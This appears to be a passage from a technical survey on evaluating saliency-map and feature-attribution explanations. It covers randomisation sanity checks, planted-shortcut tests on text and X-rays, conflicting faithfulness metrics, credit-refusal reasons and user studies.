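The order of randomisation also matters. Starting from the output leaves the lower layers intact, and they still respond strongly to some parts of the image and not to others. Binder and colleagues prove that strong signals usually stay dominant when they pass through random weights. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the stronger group raises the output of a neuron in the next layer, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of raising it more, according to their formula. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of such a network left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

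These problems may explain why two tests disagree. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than gradients on a removal test that replaced patches with blurred copies, although guided backpropagation had done worse on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the removal test is also unreliable. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, not to compare methods that pass.

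Two revised tests are meant to make comparison between methods possible. In one, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) randomises the network's layers from the input upwards and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before measuring similarity. The averaging removes much of the noise, and gradient methods then did noticeably worse. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

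Their other test doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

Score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values spread evenly over the range. If complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25, and higher is better. Guided backpropagation scored higher than plain gradients and SmoothGrad on this version, the reverse of the 2018 finding. But a histogram doesn't record where the values are, so randomly shuffling the pixels within both maps would leave the score unchanged.

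Hedström and colleagues also checked the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after minor disturbances to the image or model and different results after severe ones. Averaged over the 16 combinations they report, the original test scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smoothed version 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65. The gains are small, and in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still ranked below a map of random numbers. Every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some extent when the weights did, so all passed the simple yes-or-no check.

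Researchers still use both versions of the test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports correlations from the original test, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the entropy version on remote-sensing images.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied randomisation tests to medical images in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse) on 10,675 X-rays and pneumonia on 14,863. They tested eight explanation methods on four criteria: how well the maps located the abnormality, whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, how similar they were across two trainings of the same network, and how similar they were across two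 different networks.

A method passed the randomisation test if its maps for the trained and random networks were, on average, less alike than its maps for two different X-rays. This rule offsets some of the advantage of noise, since noisy maps of two different X-rays also have little in common. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both, as did guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which had both failed in 2018.

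The study measured how well the maps located the abnormality, using the area under the precision-recall curve, and compared them with two references. One was the average of all the marks in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient. The other was a network trained on the marks to find the abnormality.

| Map or network | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best explanation method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
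| Worst explanation method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than the average mark. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both collections, so its good location scores are weak evidence that it explains the classifier. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the abnormality better with a random network than with a trained one.

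All eight methods failed at least one criterion, which is a useful warning to hospitals, but the criteria partly conflict. XRAI's maps were the most similar across two trainings of the same network, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. A method that ignores the network's weights will do well on this test, and an edge detector would score a perfect 1. Poor location scores don't prove that a map is unfaithful, but Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate abnormalities when doctors need to know the location.

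### Planting a shortcut in text

Randomisation can show that a map depends on the model, but not that it highlights the right words. For that, the evaluator has to know which words the model uses. The main study of this kind for text is *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021). Their procedure has five steps:

1. Invent tokens that never occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", and a rule by which they determine the label.
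2. Insert them at random places in copies of real texts, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts in which only the rule predicts the label. The first model should be almost always right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Explain the first model's predictions and check whether the inserted tokens have the highest scores.

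The score is precision at *k*, the share of the top *k* tokens that belong to the shortcut, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking you have to go to find all of the shortcut's tokens. If someone had planted "throughout" in the film review, Explanation C would have a precision of 1. The map behind Explanation A puts "throughout" fourth, so its precision would be 0 and its rank 4. Sarpong and Commey point out that planting a shortcut gives a controlled answer about what the model relied on, which a human rationale cannot give.

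They tried three rules. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. They also put one token of each pair into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither was informative alone. The models trained on the mixed data were right on at least 99.7% of the test texts, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data.

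The table shows precision on long film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: with context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: with context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
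| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Every method finds the single-token shortcut in the LSTM, so testing only that shortcut would have made the methods look equally good. When the shortcut uses two tokens, gradient length finds only about half of it in the LSTM but nearly all of it in BERT. A method's success on one model is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

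Small details of a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A text model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, which the method must reduce to one score. Using the list's average instead of its length as a vector cut the precision for single tokens in BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients, starting from a padding token instead of the mask token cut the same precision from 0.99 to 0.28. Each model was trained only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance in training.

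The procedure tests methods only on the model that learned the shortcut, so a method might find the token for the wrong reason. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six attribution methods on two BERT-based classifiers and found biases towards certain words and positions, which varied with the method, the model and the random seed. A method that tends to rank unusual tokens highly might do so for "#0" even in a model that doesn't use it. The obvious control is to explain such a model too, as researchers have done with images.

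### Planting a shortcut in images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To confirm that it had learned the backgrounds, they showed it backgrounds without animals. It still answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo forest 97% of the time.

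They compared 15 methods' maps with two answer keys. The first gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The second weighted this key by the method's own map of the background without the animal. VarGrad's maps had an SSIM of only 0.075 with the first key but 0.98 with the second, the highest of any method. The second key partly tests whether a method gives the background similar maps with and without the animal, so a high score on it is weaker evidence that the method found the shortcut. The first key is probably too strict, because a model need not use every part of the background equally.

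Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing control in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a model to estimate the stage of bone development. A model counted as relying on the tag if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal models, whose predictions changed this way less than 10% of the time.

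The next table gives the SSIM between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the images contain the tag, but only one of the models uses it.

| Method | Hand X-rays: model uses tag | Hand X-rays: model ignores tag | Dog photographs: model uses tag | Dog photographs: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
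| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation produced maps that resembled the ideal map even when the model ignored the tag, a flaw that would have been missed without the control. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a sound model relied on it. For dog photographs, the plain gradient indicated the shortcut slightly more strongly in the model that did not use it than in the one that did. Perhaps the tag gets high scores because it has sharp edges.

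Adebayo and colleagues got similar results when the shortcut was a pattern of stripes, but when the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed that the model relied on it.

### Building a task around a known region

Inserted tags look artificial. An alternative is to construct the task so that only one part of the input can reveal the label. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used this approach in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to re-examine guided backpropagation's failure. They objected that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network may highlight it. Similar maps before and after randomisation would then result from the task, not from a fault in the method.

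Yona and Greenfeld therefore placed two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of objects, and made the label depend only on the first group. An espresso next to a baboon, for example, was labelled "espresso". The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but their maps for a random network covered both pictures, so both methods passed the randomisation test on this task. The paper shows example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the model learned.

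The largest test of this kind, by Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 unaltered MRI brain scans from UK Biobank, a British health research collection. The researchers constructed the quantities for the models to predict by taking measurements such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, and processing them so that each was specific to its own region. An accurate model would then have to use that region, so any importance an explanation assigned elsewhere would be an error.

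When they removed the region from the scans, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. This supports the answer key, although altering a scan can itself ruin a prediction. For a harder task, they combined measurements from several regions into "artificial diseases". For another, they trained models to predict the total damage to the brain's white matter, using each person's own lesions as the answer key. This key is less certain, because a model might also infer the damage from age-related changes elsewhere.

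One of their scores is the share of attribution inside the correct region, which evaluators also compute using regions marked by people. A low score here is much stronger evidence of an error than it is with human marks, because the experimenters chose where the information was. Of the two most common methods in brain imaging, Grad-CAM often missed the region altogether, even on simple tasks, and LRP highlighted large areas unrelated to the target. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate.

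Two explanation methods disagreed about a model that estimated people's age from their brain scans. According to LRP, the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, mattered more to the model for patients with multiple sclerosis than for healthy people, but according to SmoothGrad they mattered less. A researcher who had used only LRP might have mistaken an effect of the explanation method for a finding about the disease and reported it.

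### Do the results carry over to natural features?

Siegel, Cole and colleagues also ran the methods on ImageNet photographs, and the ranking reversed. Grad-CAM and LRP did well, while SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. They conclude that Grad-CAM and LRP suit photographs, which have sharp edges and distinct objects, but not brain scans. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite even, because nobody constructed the ImageNet labels so that the deciding region was known. The scores for photographs presumably measure overlap with the object instead. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a method that does well on photographs will do well on brain scans.

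Results from planted shortcuts are even harder to generalize to natural ones. A planted token is new to the language and predicts the label perfectly, while a natural shortcut such as "throughout" is an ordinary word that predicts the label only some of the time, and the model may combine it with many other clues. An explanation method that misses the planted token will probably do poorly on the natural shortcut too, but a method that finds the planted token may still miss the natural one.

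There is some evidence that a method tested on planted shortcuts can also find natural ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT models largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which also plants a shortcut in film reviews, includes explanations of reviews without the planted shortcut. In one review that ends "Rating: 4/10", an attribution method called HTA gives "10" a score of 0.869, far above the top scores in most of the other examples. This fits the earlier finding, but a few examples can't show how often HTA finds natural shortcuts.

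Other natural shortcuts have no location that a map could highlight. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may affect the whole image. Their results for blurred backgrounds probably apply better to such cases than their results for tags.

### Do people find a shortcut they don't know about?

A developer usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for and may have no images that contain it. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) compared maps from the shortcut model and the normal model on X-rays without the tag. The SSIM was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation, whose maps were too similar to alert anyone. Even a large difference between maps doesn't by itself point to a shortcut, because two sound models can also have very different maps. Arun and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.18 between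 SmoothGrad maps from two trainings of the same network on pneumothorax.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its score can show that an explanation contains a sign of the shortcut, but a person still has to notice and understand it.

Two experiments tested whether people can use explanations to spot a faulty model. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a model. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 when the explanation maps came from gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 when they came from integrated gradients. Most people said that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They firmly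 rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, half of whom were warned about possible shortcuts. It tested SmoothGrad, TCAV and a method that shows the most influential training images. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, such as a tag. The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut, so lower is better.

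| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but without a warning no group clearly rejected the faulty model. With a warning, only the TCAV group did. TCAV could help because someone had already thought to test for the shortcut.

These results seem to conflict with the wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which explanations helped students notice the snow. But the snow was plainly visible in the pictures, and many of the students had suspected that the model relied on it before they saw any explanation.

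## Why do faithfulness metrics rank explanations differently, and how can one choose?

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attribution methods on three image models: ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical image datasets, including CT slices, retinal scans and skin lesions. No method was best in every case, and the best method often changed with the metric. The table shows five of the methods on ResNet-50 and ImageNet.

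| Method | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower) | Infidelity (lower) | Sensitivity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.773 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.363 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

Of the 11 methods, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. SmoothGrad had the best infidelity and the worst sensitivity. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the fall in confidence, had the worst infidelity and the best sensitivity.

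The conflict between infidelity and sensitivity is the less surprising of the two. Sensitivity tests robustness by measuring how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so a map that was blank for every image would get a perfect 0. Kowsar and colleagues attribute occlusion's 0 to its fixed window, but occlusion scored 0.467 on the vision transformer with the same window, so the window can't be the full explanation.

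Insertion and deletion are both supposed to measure faithfulness, so their disagreement matters more. Insertion tends to favor spread-out maps, which may explain Grad-CAM's result, since its heatmaps are coarse. But the pattern didn't hold on one collection of CT slices. With the same type of network, Grad-CAM had the worst insertion score of the 11 methods and the fifth-best deletion score.

Kowsar and colleagues also report a "localisation" score, computed without any marked regions. They restore the highest-ranked parts of a blurred image and measure how quickly the model's confidence returns, much as in an insertion test. Occlusion came second on this score and ninth on insertion, so even two ways of restoring an image can rank methods differently. Their average ranks should be treated with caution, because Grad-CAM's average rank on the ImageNet photographs is 2.67 in the main table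 but 4.50 in the supplement.

### How reliable are the metrics?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues noticed the problem years earlier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods. To measure how well the images' rankings agree, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether different raters score a test alike. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

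One study tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using one network. The highest alpha, which measures how consistently a metric ranks the methods from image to image, was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. The method with the best average score may therefore not give the best explanation of the next image.

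The order of removal mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement value. When they removed the least important pixels first, a test in which a good map should keep the model's score high, the edge detector was among the best and gradient times input came last. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and removing those areas loses little information. Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, so the first pixels removed are evidence against the predicted class rather than irrelevant.

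Tomsett and colleagues found weak and variable correlations between the metrics and conclude that the metrics do not measure the same thing. For SHAP maps, the average drops in the model's confidence under the two pixel-removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Although this is one of the stronger correlations, it is also evidence of disagreement, because a large drop is good in one test and bad in the other. Confidence probably drops easily for some images whichever pixels are removed first. The researchers studied a single network and present the study as an illustration of what can go wrong.

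Later work tried to use or improve these reliability checks. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses correlations between metrics to identify redundant ones. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes the classifier's training to make rankings more consistent.

More consistent metrics can still give conflicting results. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, made mosaics of four photographs, two of which showed the class to be explained. Their precision score is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two, and their specificity score is the share of attribution on the other two that is negative. On ResNet-50, alpha for precision was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet, though it stayed below 0.6 on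 a smaller network. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own maps, had high precision but a specificity close to 0, because it hardly ever gives negative scores. Fresz and colleagues add that a map with one highlighted pixel in the right photograph would get perfect scores, so a consistent metric can still give a useless explanation a high score.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a one-line film review. On this review, LIME ranked last of four methods by sufficiency, but first by the share of words that an evaluator must delete, in order of importance, before the predicted class changes.

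They then tested six metrics by pairing explanations from real methods with random ones and counting how often each metric scored the real one higher. Averaged over two models and three datasets, comprehensiveness scored the real one higher in about 76% of pairs and sufficiency in about 74%. A metric that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class did so in about 9%, mainly because deleting one word rarely changes the class, so the two explanations usually tie.

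Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their test can identify a metric that hardly distinguishes real explanations from noise, but it can't determine which of the two recommended metrics to trust when they conflict. It may also favour metrics that remove words, because one of the real explanation methods in the test scores each word by deleting it.

Metrics for written explanations also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness metrics gave opposite results on 48% of a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four language models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

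### Opposite rankings without any measurement error

Metrics can disagree even when every measurement is exact. Suppose a model uses three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and gives the full input a score of 1.0. One explanation names only *a* and another names only *b*.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
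|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Feature *a* is the better explanation by sufficiency, but *b* is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are true of the model. Feature *a* is strong evidence by itself, but *b* and *c* together can almost replace it. Feature *b* achieves little alone, but *a* and *c* reach only 0.6 without it. More careful measurement would not resolve the disagreement, because the two metrics measure different properties of the same model.

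Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which each of three metrics ranks a different attribution map first. Their hypothetical model has four features, and adding a feature never lowers its score, so the disagreement does not depend on unusual model behaviour. The table gives their results, rescaled so that the full input scores 1. It labels each map by its two highest-scoring features, which are the rationale used to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

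| Top features | Infidelity (lower) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The map with an infidelity of 0 shows exactly how far the model's score drops when each feature is removed on its own. But its top two features are a poor rationale, because the model's score is only 0.05 when it is given only those two.

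### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices. An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their notation, slightly simplified:

Faithfulness of *e* = *A* [ ℓ( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′) ) ], over all altered inputs *x*′

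Here *e* is the explanation, *f*(*x*) is the model's score for the original input, ℓ rates the model's response to one altered input, and *A* combines the ratings, usually by averaging. The explanation can determine which inputs to compare, how to rate the responses, or both. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses one altered input and rates the fall in the score, while infidelity uses many and rates the explanation's prediction error on each.

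They rewrite eight metrics in this form and sort them into three groups:

| Group | Metrics | Favourable response |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | The change in output matches or follows the attribution scores |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features | The output changes when the highlighted features do |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, prediction gap on unimportant features | The output stays high with only the highlighted features, or stays the same when the others change |

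The two prediction gaps add noise to the features and measure how far the output moves, regardless of direction, so they differ from other metrics in their own groups. Explanation A of the film review had a negative comprehensiveness, but a metric that measured only the size of the change would count it in the explanation's favour.

The framework covers only metrics that compare an unchanged model's outputs on different inputs. It therefore excludes remove-and-retrain tests and tests that randomise the model's weights.

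### One incomplete requirement, or several concepts?

The three choices show where metrics differ, but not whether one metric is right. Shanklin and colleagues consider three accounts of the disagreement. Researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness. They may share one concept but measure it with different errors. Or they may share a requirement that is incomplete until someone specifies what an explanation is supposed to claim.

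Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate, but no one can check this until someone chooses what the explanation means. For example, highlighting "throughout" could mean that the model's score depends on the word, or that the word alone is enough for a high score. An attribution map could be a set of numerical predictions or just a ranking.

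Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics don't reflect rival concepts of faithfulness, because all of them share one standard of accuracy, the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. This is less convincing than it sounds, because their framework admits only metrics that use those outputs. They mention a possible rival concept, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Someone who holds that view could reject all eight metrics, however carefully an evaluator specified them. The argument works for the metrics in the table, and they limit their conclusion to roughly that scope.

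They argue against measurement error by pointing out that their framework reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics must define different quantities. But different quantities can still indicate the same thing. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures resistance, yet both indicate temperature. The example with *a*, *b* and *c* is a better argument against measurement error. If sufficiency and comprehensiveness were both imperfect measures of one true importance, someone would have to define that importance, and any definition would involve the choices that Shanklin and colleagues describe.

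Measurement error explains part of the disagreement in real benchmarks. In Tomsett and colleagues' study, changing only the replacement value changed which method ranked first. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the replacement value can be either a technical detail or part of the question being asked, depending on the setting. Repeating the comparison with several replacement values is a useful check. A disagreement that disappears was probably an artefact of the replacement value, while one that persists more likely reflects a difference in what the metrics measure.

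### Which reasons should a lender give?

If the general requirement is incomplete, the rest has to come from the setting in which the explanation is used. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule behind these notices, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but need not describe how or why that factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on applying these duties to complex algorithms, but the duties remain.

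In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

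One choice is whom to use as the reference. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone close to the approval threshold, since the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone who narrowly qualified shows this better than a comparison with someone who has an excellent record. The bank's researchers allow a reference near the threshold, but their example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

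The law allows the threshold as a reference but does not require it. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, while the other uses the average of all applicants. The notice must describe the factors the lender actually used, so a reason that merely sounds plausible is not acceptable.

How to treat factors that act together is still an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, an applicant's risk score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the score by 4, but only when both are present. A late payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

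| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the late payment and the inquiries, but the applicant would gain more by fixing either of the other two factors. Such notices are partly meant to help people find errors, yet if the lender's record of credit use was wrong, this one would give the applicant no reason to check it.

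Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in a different case, when the model adds a single penalty if either of two factors is bad and both are. Improving one factor leaves the penalty in place, so each scores 0 and the notice might mention neither. Comprehensiveness has the same problem when shortcut words are interchangeable.

Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender who uses Shapley shares needs to justify dividing joint effects this way, given the purpose of the notice. They leave the other two components of the metric, how to rate the model's responses and how to combine the ratings, for future work. A lender can use their framework to identify what needs to be justified, but can't rely on the law for all of the justification.

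### "Why this class?" or "why not that one?"

The credit notice explains why an applicant was refused rather than approved. People often want the same kind of contrast from an image classifier. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of question: "Why husky?", "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?", and questions about a wider group, such as "Why dog?". It argues that most existing metrics test only answers to the first kind.

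Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.70 for husky and 0.20 for Shih Tzu. One explanation map highlights the dog's body and another highlights its eyes. The probabilities below are invented.

| Image | Husky | Shih Tzu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Body removed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Eyes removed | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

An ordinary deletion test ranks the body above the eyes, because removing the body lowers the husky score by 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the eyes. But the body is evidence for both breeds. The eyes are the better answer to "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?", because the model can't distinguish the breeds without them.

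Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for such questions. Their contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) tracks the difference between the probabilities of two classes, A and B, while they black out 10% to 90% of the pixels:

CCS = area under the curve of *f*_A(altered image) − *f*_B(altered image)

A is the model's top class and B is the highest-scoring alternative from the same group. As printed, the formula applies to a map of the evidence for B over A, so removing that evidence should leave A well ahead, and a higher score is better. If an evaluator instead removes the evidence for A over B, as in the husky example, a lower score is better. Anyone who reuses the metric has to check which map the code produces.

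The other three metrics handle groups of classes. One measures the average fall in probability across a group, such as all types of car. Another tests what distinguishes one class from the rest of its group, and the last compares two groups, such as cars and trucks. Under these metrics, a good explanation should lower the scores of the classes it supports and, when the metric compares them with alternatives, raise the scores of those alternatives.

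On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, integrated gradients beat SHAP on deletion (18.45 against 20.29, where lower is better), but SHAP had the higher CCS (15.91 against 13.48). The two metrics scored different maps, because Elisha and colleagues adapted the methods to produce contrastive maps for CCS, so the result only resembles the kind of reversal that Shanklin and colleagues describe. It shows that a method that does well on one question may not do well on another, but not that the same map is faithful by one metric and unfaithful by the other.

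The rankings also differed only slightly. Among the five methods tested on this network, only neighbouring methods changed places. Iterated integrated attributions, which three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop, came first on both scores. It came only third on an older contrastive metric, which Elisha and colleagues took as a sign that the older metric was flawed. They may be right, but a good result for their own method is not enough to support a new metric. A stronger argument for contrastive metrics is that "why this class?" and "why not that one?" can have different answers.

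### Choosing a metric for a purpose

To choose a metric, an evaluator can start with what readers will take the explanation to mean. A developer who plans to remove a suspected shortcut needs to know what the model depends on, so comprehensiveness or deletion is suitable. Someone who wants a short extract that preserves the model's answer needs sufficiency or insertion. If people will read the numbers in a map as predicted changes in the output, the infidelity metric is appropriate. If they will use the map to tell two diagnoses apart, the test should measure the difference between the two.

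Averaging the ranks from several metrics still involves a choice, because it gives equal weight to each property they measure. In Kowsar and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 and ImageNet, guided backpropagation has the best average rank across insertion, deletion, infidelity, sensitivity and the score they call localisation (counted once), but it doesn't come first on any of them. The evaluator also needs to choose the metric before seeing the results. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, guided integrated gradients and occlusion each come first on at least one of those five scores, so a researcher who chose afterwards could present any of the four as the best.

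## Do better-scoring explanations help people more?

Even a well-chosen metric tests only the explanation and the model. Whether an explanation helps also depends on the person using it, since a doctor may misread or ignore an accurate heatmap. Researchers therefore run experiments to compare how well people do a task with and without explanations. Many of these experiments are in medicine, where participants usually diagnose a scan with a model's help.

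### How to measure usefulness

One measure of whether explanations help people is how well people predict the model's output. Researchers have used it for written reasons, such as the one about eagles and penguins, and they can use it for heatmaps by asking people to guess how the model will label a new image. It tests whether people understand the model, but someone can correctly predict that a model will call a tumour malignant without knowing whether it is.

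An experiment can show whether explanations help people catch mistakes only if it includes cases that the model gets wrong. The share of wrong answers that people accept measures over-reliance, and the share of right answers that they reject measures under-reliance. An evaluator needs both figures, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error but also rejects every right answer. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for uncritical acceptance of a computer's answers.

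Joint accuracy is how often people are right after seeing the model's answer. It depends heavily on how good the model is, since a doctor can match an accurate model by copying its answers.

Many studies only ask people how much they trust the model. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 94 radiographers and radiography students look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, using heatmaps and a model's diagnoses. Participants' trust in the model fell during the study, which was sensible because it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. An evaluator who treated higher trust as better would have counted the drop against the explanations.

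### Comparing with the prediction alone

An explanation normally comes with a prediction, and the prediction can help people by itself. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment has to compare people who see both with people who see only the prediction.

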